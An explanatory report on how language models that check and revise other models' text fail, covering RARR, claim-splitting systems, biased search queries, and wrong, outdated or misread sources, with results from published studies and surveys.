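# When language models check and correct language models: how the search and revision loop fails

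## How a language model checks and corrects another model's text

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. These models write fluently on almost any subject, but prediction alone does not check whether a statement is true, so false statements appear in the same assured tone as true ones. Researchers call this failure hallucination.

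A common remedy is to run the text through a language model again. The model picks out claims, searches the web for evidence on each, compares the claim with the evidence, and rewrites any claim that disagrees with it. Sometimes it then repeats the process on the new version. This is the search and revision loop. In this report, the writer is the model that produced the text, the checker is the model (or the system built around one) that judges it, and the reviser is the model that changes it afterwards. The checker and reviser are often the same model, and one model can fill all three roles.

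### Why the check goes to a model

Late in 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the leading AI assistants thousands of questions about the news. Nearly half of the answers had at least one significant flaw, and about one in five had serious inaccuracies, including some invented details, according to *Koristimo AI mnogo više nego što mu verujemo*, an article in the Serbian outlet Kurir. Newer models have since replaced those assistants, so these rates are dated, but the problem persists. The article also cites a public database that by the middle of 2026 held more than 1,500 court filings with AI-generated citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

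Many people check AI output themselves, but it takes them a long time. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting most new submissions to its open source bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Automated reports, most of them invalid, had flooded the program, and engineers were spending their days sorting them. Observer's *The A.I. Risk Nobody Audits* (2026), an opinion piece, treats the episode as typical because verifying an answer now takes more effort than producing one. It cites a survey of 154 American research professionals for the vendor Knit, in which 90% said they spend about seven hours a week repairing AI output. Help Net Security's *The AI oversight paradox* (2026) describes a survey by the employment company Globalization Partners in which most workers said they were spending more time checking and editing AI-assisted work.

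Others skip the check. In a survey of 2,000 British workers for the training company O'Reilly, only 24% verified an AI answer before acting on it, and 39% had acted on one that was inaccurate or unsuitable, according to TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*. The companies behind these surveys all sell products or services related to the findings, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the surveys agree on the direction, and a second model is an attractive way to check answers because it takes only seconds.

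Many people already use one AI tool to check another. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026), an article on the trade site IT Pro, reports a survey of British business leaders by the market research firm GWI. In it, 36% said they cross-check one AI tool's output with another, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. In a smaller survey for *Using AI You Don’t Trust* (2026), Databox asked just over 100 business users in June 2026 how they had verified AI output in the past month. The most common answer, at 37%, was putting the same question to a different AI, while 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data. Databox then showed respondents a summary with planted errors, and those who went back to the source data caught nearly three times as many as those who relied on a second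 AI. This comparison is weak evidence at most, because the groups must have been small and Databox sells tools for connecting AI to source data.

Microsoft has built this arrangement into Critique, a feature of the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it announced on its blog in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). Researcher is a "deep research" agent, a system that plans a line of inquiry, searches repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. One of OpenAI's GPT models drafts the report, and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before delivery. Microsoft still lists the feature under its early-access program. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes the company's claim of a 13.8% higher score on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade*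 reports that the comparison is with Perplexity's competing product. The figure doesn't show how much the second model contributed, because it doesn't compare Researcher with and without the reviewer.

### RARR, step by step

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, shows the loop most plainly. It describes a system that takes a passage from any language model and returns a revised passage with a short list of web excerpts that support it. Nearly every step uses PaLM, then Google's largest language model, without further training. The prompt for each task includes a handful of worked examples for PaLM to follow, a technique known as few-shot prompting.

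One of those worked examples uses a passage about the nose. The researchers supplied it as a demonstration for PaLM, so it shows what they wanted the system to do and is not evidence of how well it performs. The passage has four short sentences: the nose switches back and forth between nostrils; during sleep it switches about every 45 minutes; this prevents a buildup of mucus; and it is called the nasal cycle.

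RARR first generates questions about the passage. The demonstration has four, including whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often, and why. RARR runs PaLM on the passage three times and pools the questions, which makes it less likely to leave a claim without a question.

RARR then sends each question to Google Search. It takes the top five pages, slides a four-sentence window across each page to get excerpts, and ranks the excerpts with a smaller model trained to score how relevant a text is to a query. It keeps only the best excerpt per question. For the question about frequency, the demonstration supplies an article stating that the congestion switches about every two hours on average, according to a small 2016 study in *PLOS One*.

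The next step uses what Gao and colleagues call the agreement model, which is PaLM with another prompt. It takes the passage, one question and one excerpt, and checks whether the passage and excerpt imply the same answer to that question. The prompt makes PaLM write out both answers before the verdict. Here, the passage gives 45 minutes and the article gives two hours, so the verdict is that they disagree.

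The edit model runs only after a disagreement. PaLM, prompted a third way, first identifies the wrong span, then rewrites the passage with only that span changed, for example from "45 minutes" to "2 hours". The system discards any edit that alters more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text. It then moves to the next question and excerpt, carrying forward any edits it has kept. Nothing in the design stops a poor excerpt late in the sequence from overwriting a good repair.

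Finally RARR assembles the attribution report, at most five excerpts out of everything it found. With $q_1, \ldots, q_N$ for the questions and $A$ for a candidate set of excerpts $e$, it picks the set with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{Cover}(A, q_{1:N}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{e \in A} S_{\text{relevance}}(q_i, e)$$

where $S_{\text{relevance}}$ is the score from the ranking model. Put in words, every question should have at least one excerpt in the report that is closely about it. Being about a question is a weaker thing than supporting the answer in the text, and a reader of the report has to bear that in mind.

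In the nose example, the corrected sentence keeps the original's opening, "When you sleep", but the article gives an average and the quoted part does not mention sleep. A strict reader would not say that the article supports the corrected sentence. Researchers chose this demonstration by hand and still missed the qualifier, so a model that imitates it will probably make similar mistakes.

### Attribution and preservation

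To tell whether the revision had helped, Gao and colleagues needed two measures. Attribution is the share of a text that a cited source supports, whether or not the source is right. Human raters took each sentence $s$ of the revised text $y$ and asked whether a reader would accept the statement "According to $A$, $s$", with $A$ the attribution report. A fully supported sentence scores 1, any other 0, and the text gets the average:

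$$\mathrm{Attr}_{\text{AIS}}(y, A) = \underset{s \in y}{\mathrm{avg}}\ \mathrm{AIS}(s, A)$$

AIS stands for "attributable to identified sources". Human ratings are slow, so during development the team used a substitute, in which a separate model estimates the probability that an excerpt entails a sentence. Each sentence takes the score of its best excerpt:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_{\text{auto}}(y, A) = \underset{s \in y}{\mathrm{avg}}\ \max_{e \in A}\ \mathrm{NLI}(e, s)$$

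Attribution alone is trivially easy to maximize. An editor could delete the passage and paste in any page it had retrieved, and the result would score 100%, because every page supports itself. Hence the second measure, preservation: how much of the original text and its intent survives. Raters judged whether the revision $y$ kept the intent of the original $x$ completely, which gives a score $\mathrm{Pres}_{\text{intent}}$ of 1 or 0. A formula penalizes needless changes of wording:

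$$\mathrm{Pres}_{\text{Lev}}(x, y) = \max\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(x, y)}{\mathrm{length}(x)},\ 0\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Turning "45 minutes" into "2 hours" takes seven of them. The nose passage is 170 characters long, so the correction scores $1 - 7/170$, or about 0.96. The pasted web page would score close to zero. The product of the two scores is the combined preservation,

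$$\mathrm{Pres}_{\text{comb}}(x, y) = \mathrm{Pres}_{\text{intent}}(x, y) \cdot \mathrm{Pres}_{\text{Lev}}(x, y)$$

which drops to zero as soon as the intent has changed, however few characters the editor touched. The harmonic mean of attribution and combined preservation gives one overall figure, which is low if either part is low.

The tests used 150 passages for each combination of writer and task type. Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two earlier systems, EFEC and LaMDA. EFEC is an editor that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia passages, and it used the same evidence as RARR. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, has its own research step, so it also has its own starting values.

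| Text under revision | System | Attribution before → after (%) | Intent preserved (%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, answers to factual questions | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 57.0 |
| | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 24.9 |
| PaLM, chains of reasoning | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 45.9 |
| | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
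| LaMDA, replies in a dialogue | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 41.5 |
| | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 16.6 |

EFEC, the older editor, always scores higher than RARR on attribution alone, but it can do so by deleting information. For example, a passage about an Indian government pay commission named the judge who headed it and dated its creation to 2014 and its report to 2016. RARR correctly changed 2016 to 2015 and left the rest alone. EFEC returned one sentence saying that the commission was created in 2014, which was fully supported but omitted the judge and the report. EFEC was trained on single sentences, so it tended to reduce whole passages to one sentence, which is easier to support. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier systems weren't designed for this task, and the comparison is better read as an illustration of the trade-off between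 attribution and preserving the original text than as a contest.

Editing raised the share of fully supported sentences in PaLM's factual answers by a modest eight points, from 35.4% to 43.4%. The "before" column already counts the evidence that the search found, so retrieval alone accounts for the 35.4%. When the researchers edited 30 of these passages by hand until they judged every sentence supported, they kept a preservation score of 88%, for an overall score of 93.6 against RARR's 57.0. PaLM is several generations behind current models, so 43.4% is not an estimate of what a checker achieves now. The measures and the trade-off between them are still much more useful than the figures.

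### Supported is not the same as true

Gao and colleagues avoid calling their own work "fact-checking" because "attribution does not entail correctness". If the small study behind the two-hour figure was mistaken, the corrected passage about the nose is false despite its citation. A true sentence can also lack support. Hardly any web pages state that "video games require electricity", so the search returns pages on related subjects and the sentence remains unsupported.

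The researchers' own data show that attribution can rise while accuracy falls. To measure accuracy, they had PaLM extract a short answer to the original question from each revised passage. On factual questions, the accuracy of those answers rose by roughly 5% after RARR's edits. On the reasoning tasks, attribution rose by seven points, but accuracy fell for all three systems, by up to 2.6%. The researchers suspect that misleading search results contributed, and that RARR corrects a premise without changing the conclusion that rested on it.

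Checks also differ in whether they use outside evidence. In the simplest check without it, usually called self-correction, a model receives its own answer with an instruction to find and fix the mistakes. This can catch a slip in arithmetic, or a date that contradicts an earlier sentence, because the text itself contains what the checker needs. For a fact about the world, the checker can rely only on what it learned in training, and if the same model wrote the text, that is also where the error came from. A search can supply information the writer may not have had, but it makes the verdict depend on the quality of a web page. This is probably still an improvement in most cases. Putting the question to a second chatbot, a habit that GWI and Databox found among business users, uses no outside evidence unless that chatbot searches and somebody looks at what it found.

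### Misses and false alarms

A checker can miss a wrong claim or raise a false alarm by flagging a right one. Its miss rate is the share of wrong claims it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of right claims it flags. Suppose a text makes 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and a checker flags 14 of the wrong claims and 8 of the right ones. Its miss rate is 30%. Its false alarm rate is only 10%, but 8 of its 22 flags, more than a third, are false alarms.

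Both definitions compare the checker's verdict with the truth, not with the evidence it found. If a checker flags a correct claim because it conflicts with an outdated page, that is a false alarm, even though the comparison was sound. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker can avoid all false alarms by passing every claim or avoid all misses by flagging every claim.

Adding an automatic reviser makes the checker's false alarms more harmful. A missed error leaves the text no worse than it was. When the checker wrongly flags a true sentence, a human editor wastes a few minutes, but an automatic reviser can replace the sentence with a false one and attach a citation.

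### What later systems changed

SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, splits a long answer into single facts, runs several searches on each and rates the fact as supported or not, but does not edit the answer. FIRE varies the number of searches. After each one, the model either gives its verdict or, if the evidence looks too thin, writes another query. RARR instead chooses all its questions before it searches and keeps one excerpt for each.

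*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that differs more in how it reaches a verdict. It too splits the answer into single claims, which it calls atoms, and rewrites pronouns and incomplete names so that each atom makes sense alone. It then builds a graph that links atoms to retrieved passages, and passages to one another, wherever a model finds that one text entails or contradicts another. Every atom starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, while a passage from a reliable source starts high, for instance at 0.99. The system combines all the links to compute a final probability for each atom, then labels the atom true if the probability is above 0.5, false if it is below, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5. Other passages can therefore outweigh a single bad page, which in RARR could cause an edit on its own.

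The reviser then receives the false and unverified atoms with the evidence linked to them and writes a new version. The loop repeats until factual precision, the number of supported atoms divided by the number of all atoms, reaches a threshold or stops rising. Precision can be gamed in the same way as attribution. If an answer has ten atoms and six are supported, deleting the other four raises precision from 0.6 to 1.0 without telling the reader anything new. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore also report recall, the number of supported atoms relative to a fixed target. With a target of ten, recall stays at 0.6 after the deletions. They report clear improvements in precision over rival methods, but the same assessor guides the corrections and computed those scores, so some of the gain may come from fitting the text to that assessor.

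The two systems also differ in how they handle claims when the search finds no evidence for or against them. RARR tends to keep these claims, which preserves true but obscure statements along with fabricated ones. FactCorrector flags them for removal, which catches more fabrications but also puts true statements at risk. The better policy depends on the text, and would differ between a medical leaflet and a chatty blog post.

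A deep research agent, such as Microsoft's, searches before and during the writing, whereas RARR searches after the writer has finished. The agent's draft therefore arrives with citations, and the reviewer has to check whether each one supports its sentence. The reviewer may also do much more than correct facts. Microsoft describes Claude's pass in Critique as strengthening "structure and completeness", which allows the reviser to change sentences that had nothing wrong with them.

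### Where the loop can fail

- The checker never picks out the claim, or turns it into a query that brings back nothing useful.
- The search finds a page that is wrong, out of date, or about something slightly different, as with the average that ended up in a sentence about sleep.
- The right page is there and the verdict is still wrong.
- The reviser changes more than the verdict called for, or repairs one sentence and leaves standing the others that depended on it.
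- Another round undoes a good repair, or the loop runs on because its own score keeps rising while the text gets no better.
- Writer and checker make the same mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation.
- Nobody has tried the checker on known answers, meaning claims whose correct verdict somebody settled independently of it, so its miss rate is anyone's guess.
- The person at the end sees that a check has taken place and does not look any further.

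## Choosing claims and writing search queries

RARR turns a passage directly into questions. Most later systems first have a language model split the passage into separate claims, then search for evidence on each one. Splitting shows which part of a long answer is wrong, but the checker can miss anything left off the list of claims, because the later steps work from that list and rarely return to the passage.

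### From a passage to a list of claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that splits text into claims in three stages. A language model takes one sentence at a time, along with some surrounding text and the question the text answers. It first drops anything that evidence couldn't prove or disprove, such as advice or opinion. Then it looks for ambiguity, as in "They will update the policy next year", where it is unclear who will update which policy, and when. If the surrounding text settles this, the model writes the answer into the sentence. If not, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside, including any clear parts. Finally, the model splits what remains into claims that make sense alone and puts whatever it inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for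 peace [in the Middle East]".

Systems differ in which claims they check. The splitter in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps only claims about a single event or state, with the times, places and other modifiers needed to identify it. It found 0.03 such claims per sentence in short stories by GPT-4, and 2.31 in the same model's continuations of recent non-fiction books. SAFE extracts every claim and then filters them. Its extraction step produced claims like "3.2 is a number", and Song and colleagues found that the filter also removed claims that a search could have verified. Other systems rank claims by public interest or potential harm, a test that Metropolitansky and Larson reject as too subjective.

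### One passage worked through

Here is a passage made up for illustration:

> Born in Kraków, Marie Curie was until the 1960s the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes. Her daughter Irène won the chemistry prize in 1935. She died in 1956.

It contains one error, since Curie came from Warsaw. Suppose the splitter returns this list:

- Marie Curie is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes.
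- Irène Joliot-Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1935.
- Marie Curie died in 1956.

The splitter dropped "until the 1960s" from the claim about two prizes. Linus Pauling also won two, so the search contradicts the claim and the checker flags a statement that was true in the original passage. In the claim about 1956, the splitter took "she" to mean Marie, when the passage meant Irène. Marie died in 1934, so a reviser acting on that evidence would change 1956 to 1934, and the passage would then say that Irène died a year before she won her prize. The splitter also left the birthplace, the passage's only error, off the list, so nobody searches for it. The checker therefore flags two true statements and misses the error, even though the searches and comparisons were all sound.

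Real splitters make similar mistakes. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives an example from a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The splitter from FActScore, a 2023 system that breaks text into the smallest possible facts, returned "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't name the aircraft or say what the factor affects. VeriScore's splitter dropped that part of the passage.

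A claim can also look complete when it is missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith defends government regulation. If the claim is written as "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find him opposing regulation of healthcare or AI, and the checker would then call the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore judge a claim by whether restoring its context would change the verdict.

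### How much the splitters leave out

Metropolitansky and Larson measured coverage by running four splitters, all using the same GPT-4o model, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They broke every sentence into small pieces of information and checked which pieces the splitters' claims covered. DnD, in the table, is another research system.

| Splitter | Checkable pieces covered (%) | Uncheckable pieces kept out (%) | Claims that follow from the source (%) |
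|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6 | 88.8 | 99.0 |
| DnD | 92.2 | 19.5 | 89.1 |
| SAFE | 87.4 | 26.2 | 96.6 |
| VeriScore | 56.1 | 96.9 | 99.2 |

With VeriScore's splitter, about 44% of the checkable content never reaches the search. That may be tolerable for comparing the factuality of different models, VeriScore's original purpose, but it's a serious gap in a system meant to correct a text, because even a perfect verdict step couldn't recover what the splitter dropped. The comparison comes from Claimify's own developers, and a model did most of the labeling, though the developers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels on a sample of 80 sentences.

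They also checked claims with and without their full context, searching separately for each version. The two verdicts conflicted for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitter and search engine, so Claimify's lead on this measure was small. In most of these conflicts, the claim passed without its context and failed with it. Losing context therefore seems to hide errors somewhat more often than it creates false alarms, although longer claims are also harder to support, and separate searches can return different pages by chance.

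Newer splitters look better when people read their output. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for veterinary answers, reports faults in 11 of 120 segments, and correcting those by hand barely changed the scores. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims that found one that misstated its source and 13 that couldn't stand alone. But the claim about John Smith would probably pass such a check, because its fault shows up only in the search results.

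One way to keep qualifiers is to store them as separate parts of a claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The system records the population as the core fact and the date and exclusion as qualifiers. The search query contains all three, and the checker can mark the date wrong without rejecting the rest. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, using a large Qwen model, TriQua's factuality scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. The gain is modest, but a reviser would benefit from knowing which part of a claim to change.

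### Finer splitting and the final verdict

Smaller claims are easier to judge, but every extra claim means another search that can go wrong. Hu and colleagues write the trade-off as

$$\Delta A = A(k_d)\,(1-E) - A(k_o)\,(1-e_r)$$

where $\Delta A$ is the change in accuracy from splitting. $A(k)$ is the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ for the original and $k_d$ for the average piece after splitting. The chance that a single search misleads the checker is $e_r$, and $E$ combines the errors from splitting with those from all the searches. If each search misleads the checker 5% of the time, independently of the others, eight searches have a 34% chance of including at least one that does.

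To find when splitting a text into claims improves checking, researchers built texts of one to nine sentences from Copilot answers and had GPT-4o split each into a set number of claims. They scored the verdicts with F1, which combines the share of the checker's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. For single sentences, F1 was 0.94 when they were checked whole and 0.85 when they were split into nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it was 0.62 whole, 0.73 with six claims, and 0.62 with nine.

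Whether splitting claims helps also depends on the checker's strength. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's fine splitting raised the balanced accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%. (Balanced accuracy averages the results on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%.) The same splitting cut the stronger MiniCheck from 80.0% to 71.1%. In tests with GPT-4 in *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting changed the results very little, at two to four times the cost. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so if the pattern holds they should need less splitting.

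Some of the damage from splitting an answer into claims can be repaired. Hu and colleagues prompted a model to look for errors in the list of claims and rewrite it before the search. On ChatGPT answers to general knowledge questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this raised balanced accuracy with FActScore's splitting from 57.9% to 67.0%. Balanced accuracy was 65.3% without any splitting, so the extra step recovered what splitting had lost and added only 1.7 points.

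These experiments measure the accuracy of one verdict on a whole text, but a reviser has to know which sentence to change. A correcting system therefore needs to split the text to some extent, even if that slightly lowers accuracy. Splitting can also expose an error that a single verdict would miss. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can hide a contradiction in the third, so it rejects the whole claim if any part fails.

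Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that studies of splitting claims disagree so much largely because some give each small claim its own evidence and others don't. They split 399 rumours from Twitter and had annotators mark the sentences relevant to each part. When the model Qwen3-14B received every part with its own evidence and the correct verdict on that part, its F1 for the whole rumour rose from 0.56 to 0.63. Repeating the same block of evidence after every part gave 0.59, a gain that could be due to chance. On another collection, MMM-Fact, repeated evidence without the verdicts lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

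But the 0.63 depended on correct verdicts on the parts, which no working system would have. Without them, matched evidence gave 0.55, slightly worse than not splitting. With verdicts the model predicted, it gave 0.60, but results varied enough between runs that this may not be a real improvement. Matched evidence probably helps, but only if the verdicts are reasonably good.

### How the query steers the verdict

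VeriScore sends each claim to Google word for word as the search query. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this method, running it with GPT-5. When Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with their search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. Few of the claims may have been false, but the low rate of contradiction is weak evidence of that, because a search for a false statement also tends to return pages that share its wording or pages that don't address it.

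*Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies confirmation bias in how language models choose what evidence to test, rather than the usual kind, which is giving too much weight to evidence that fits an existing belief. A checker can read every page fairly and still reach the wrong verdict if its query returned only pages that agree with the claim.

Gao and colleagues compared RARR's generated questions with two simpler kinds of query, the whole passage and each of its sentences. The table gives attribution scores from their automatic measure before and after editing.

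| Search query | Factual answers (%) | Chains of reasoning (%) | Replies in a dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated questions | 45.6 → 54.9 | 37.6 → 45.1 | 18.8 → 29.4 |
| Each sentence | 49.1 → 52.1 | 43.7 → 44.3 | 19.0 → 19.6 |
| Whole passage | 45.4 → 47.2 | 39.4 → 30.3 | 19.7 → 20.6 |

Whole-passage queries did badly because the search results tended not to focus on the parts that lacked support. On the first two tasks, sentence queries started with higher scores than questions but gained much less from editing. This would make sense if sentence queries find pages that already agree with the text, leaving little to edit. In dialogue they gained almost nothing, probably because replies are full of pronouns, which are of little use in a search query.

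On factual answers, the overall score, which combines attribution with preservation, is nearly the same for questions (68.1) and sentences (67.8). Gao and colleagues suspected that sentence queries were benefiting from PaLM's tendency to write like Wikipedia, so they removed Wikipedia from the search results. The score fell to 64.3 for questions and 60.3 for sentences. On the reasoning tasks, where sentences had scored slightly higher than questions, they now scored lower.

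The RARR paper's clearest example of query bias is the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." Used as a query, the sentence returned an article that made the same claim about California. RARR's question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", returned a newer article that said South Carolina had overtaken California. RARR then had more to edit, which lowered its overall score. The wording of a query can thus determine which answer the checker retrieves, but the question didn't necessarily retrieve the right one. California has long been far ahead in federal crop statistics, so the newer article was probably wrong, and RARR would have left a true sentence unchanged if it had used the "biased" query.

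It is less clear how much this bias affects the verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers prompted Llama 3.1 to take one side or the other before it searched. About half the documents it retrieved appeared in only one condition, yet the final verdicts shifted by at most 4%. The researchers interpreted this small shift as robustness. It may also mean that the model was relying on what it had learned in training, which they found was enough to judge about half the claims.

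### Remedies and what they cost

Wording search queries neutrally takes little extra work, since the system has to write them anyway. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) contrasts "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" with "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?", which assumes harm. Both are prompts for a language model, but search queries can contain similar assumptions. RARR's demonstration about the nose includes "Why does your nostril switch?", which assumes that it does. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) proposes questions that make no such assumptions. RARR's comparison suggests that questions help, but it doesn't separate the effect of neutral wording from that of asking about one point at a time.

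Another approach is to search for the opposite of the claim as well. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) has a model write the negation of each claim and searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both. This doubles the number of searches, and good negations are hard to write. One of the paper's examples turns "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which means the same thing. Another turns a claim about too little vitamin B12 into one about too much, and both could be true.

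Telling a model to look for contrary evidence doesn't guarantee that it will use what it finds. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments that planted a hypothesis before a model searched artificial collections containing equal amounts of evidence for a right and a wrong answer. One model still adopted the planted wrong answer in about 45% of the runs in which it had opened contrary evidence, by an approximate measure. The experiments also tested instructions to seek disconfirming evidence or to read at least one source for each candidate answer, but opening more contrary evidence did not necessarily improve accuracy.

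Generating questions several times can catch claims that a single run misses. RARR pools the questions from three runs, and when Gao and colleagues inspected 40 examples, the pooled questions covered every aspect of the text in more than 80% of them. That figure doesn't show how much the two extra runs contributed. The extra runs add two model calls per passage, plus a search for every new question.

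*VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore extracts an average of 23 claims from a 14-sentence answer, and that the whole process takes about 60 calls to models and search engines and roughly 100 seconds. Most of these calls are searches and verdicts. One more query per claim, to look for contrary evidence, would add 23 searches.

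## Wrong, outdated and misread sources

When a text disagrees with a retrieved page, the search and revision loop changes the text to match the page. This works if the page is true, current and about the same thing as the claim, and if the checker reads it correctly. Any of these conditions can fail on its own, and a fix for one failure often doesn't help with the others.

### How a source misleads the checker

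When a false page contradicts a true statement, the checker correctly finds a disagreement, and the reviser replaces the statement with the error and cites the page. If the writer was wrong and a page contains the same mistake, the checker passes the claim. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. One of Google's Gemini models correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

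An outdated page can mislead a checker even though it was correct when it was written. In a later Full Fact trial, several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly living allowance for asylum seekers in Britain, though a rate of £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025, according to the Turkish news site TRT Haber. A checker that retrieves the old figure will pass an outdated answer and may "correct" a current one. Reading the page more carefully won't help, so the checker has to find out how old the page is and whether the fact has changed since.

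Gao and colleagues give a good example of an accurate page that misled RARR because it was about something else. RARR received a passage that correctly named NBC as the network that aired the crime drama *In the Heat of the Night*, with dates from 1988 to 1992. The search found a page from MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, with the line "Watch In the Heat of the Night on MeTV". The page was about where to watch the show now, but RARR used it as evidence of where the show first aired. The agreement model must have reported a conflict between NBC and MeTV, and the revised passage has the show airing on MeTV from 1988 to 1992. The edit replaced a single word, so it stayed within RARR's limit on large changes and would look harmless to anyone comparing the two versions.

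The agreement step does stop some edits like this. When Gao and colleagues switched it off, RARR retrieved a general page about ballast water as a route for invasive species. It then replaced ocean currents with ballast water in a sentence about how the crown-of-thorns starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, measured how much search agents are misled by true pages about a similar but different question. In one example, the question asks for the official Best Picture winner, a page correctly names the film initially announced, and the agent answers with that film. They tested three models on four sets of difficult questions, with and without such pages in the search results. The pages lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 at most.

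The damage varied widely between models. On one set of questions, Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of the added pages in 74 of 100 runs and lost 17.3 points, while Gemini 3 Flash opened one in only 2 runs and lost 3.3. On another set, Gemini scored 9 points higher with the added pages, since a true fact about a neighboring question can also serve as a clue. When GPT-5 mini was told to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it, it adopted the neighboring answer in 14.3% of runs instead of 20.7%. Its accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so some of the runs that avoided the neighboring answer must have ended in a different wrong one.

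A checker can have the right page and still misread it. On August 4, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. According to TRT Haber, Full Fact found that Gemini had taken the total up to August 1, which was 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. Both numbers and the subtraction were correct, but the result still included arrivals on August 1. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* describes a worse case, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot read a journalist's court reports and accused him of the crimes he had covered.

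Misreading isn't rare, although the best-known figure overstates it. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that nearly half of the answers in the public broadcasters' study from late 2025 were flawed, even though the broadcasters had given the chatbots access to their content. Fewer than half of those flawed answers had serious inaccuracies, so other faults must account for much of the total.

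### When a source contradicts what the model learned

Models learn many facts in training, so a checker often has two answers available, the one it learned and the one on the page. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts that researchers in 2021 swapped names in documents and found that models tended to stick with what they had learned. Later work attributed this to how crude the swaps were, and found that models readily followed contrary evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

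In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, first without a document and then with one whose answer they had altered to varying degrees. Altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and altered names ranged from near matches to comical ones. The table gives the results for cases where the model's first answer differed from the document's and one of the two was right.

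| Model | Dropped a right answer for the wrong document (%) | Kept its right answer (%) | Kept a wrong answer when the document was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 5.7 |

(In the remaining cases the model gave a third answer.)

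Models very rarely insisted on a wrong answer when the document had the right one, but they also dropped right answers when the document was wrong. Whether a search helps overall therefore depends on how often the pages are right. When GPT-4o was wrong and the document was right, it adopted the document's answer 90.3% of the time. When it was right and the document was wrong, it failed to keep its own right answer 67.3% of the time. On these figures, searching would help GPT-4o overall if the first situation was at least three quarters as common as the second. For Claude Opus, half as common would be enough.

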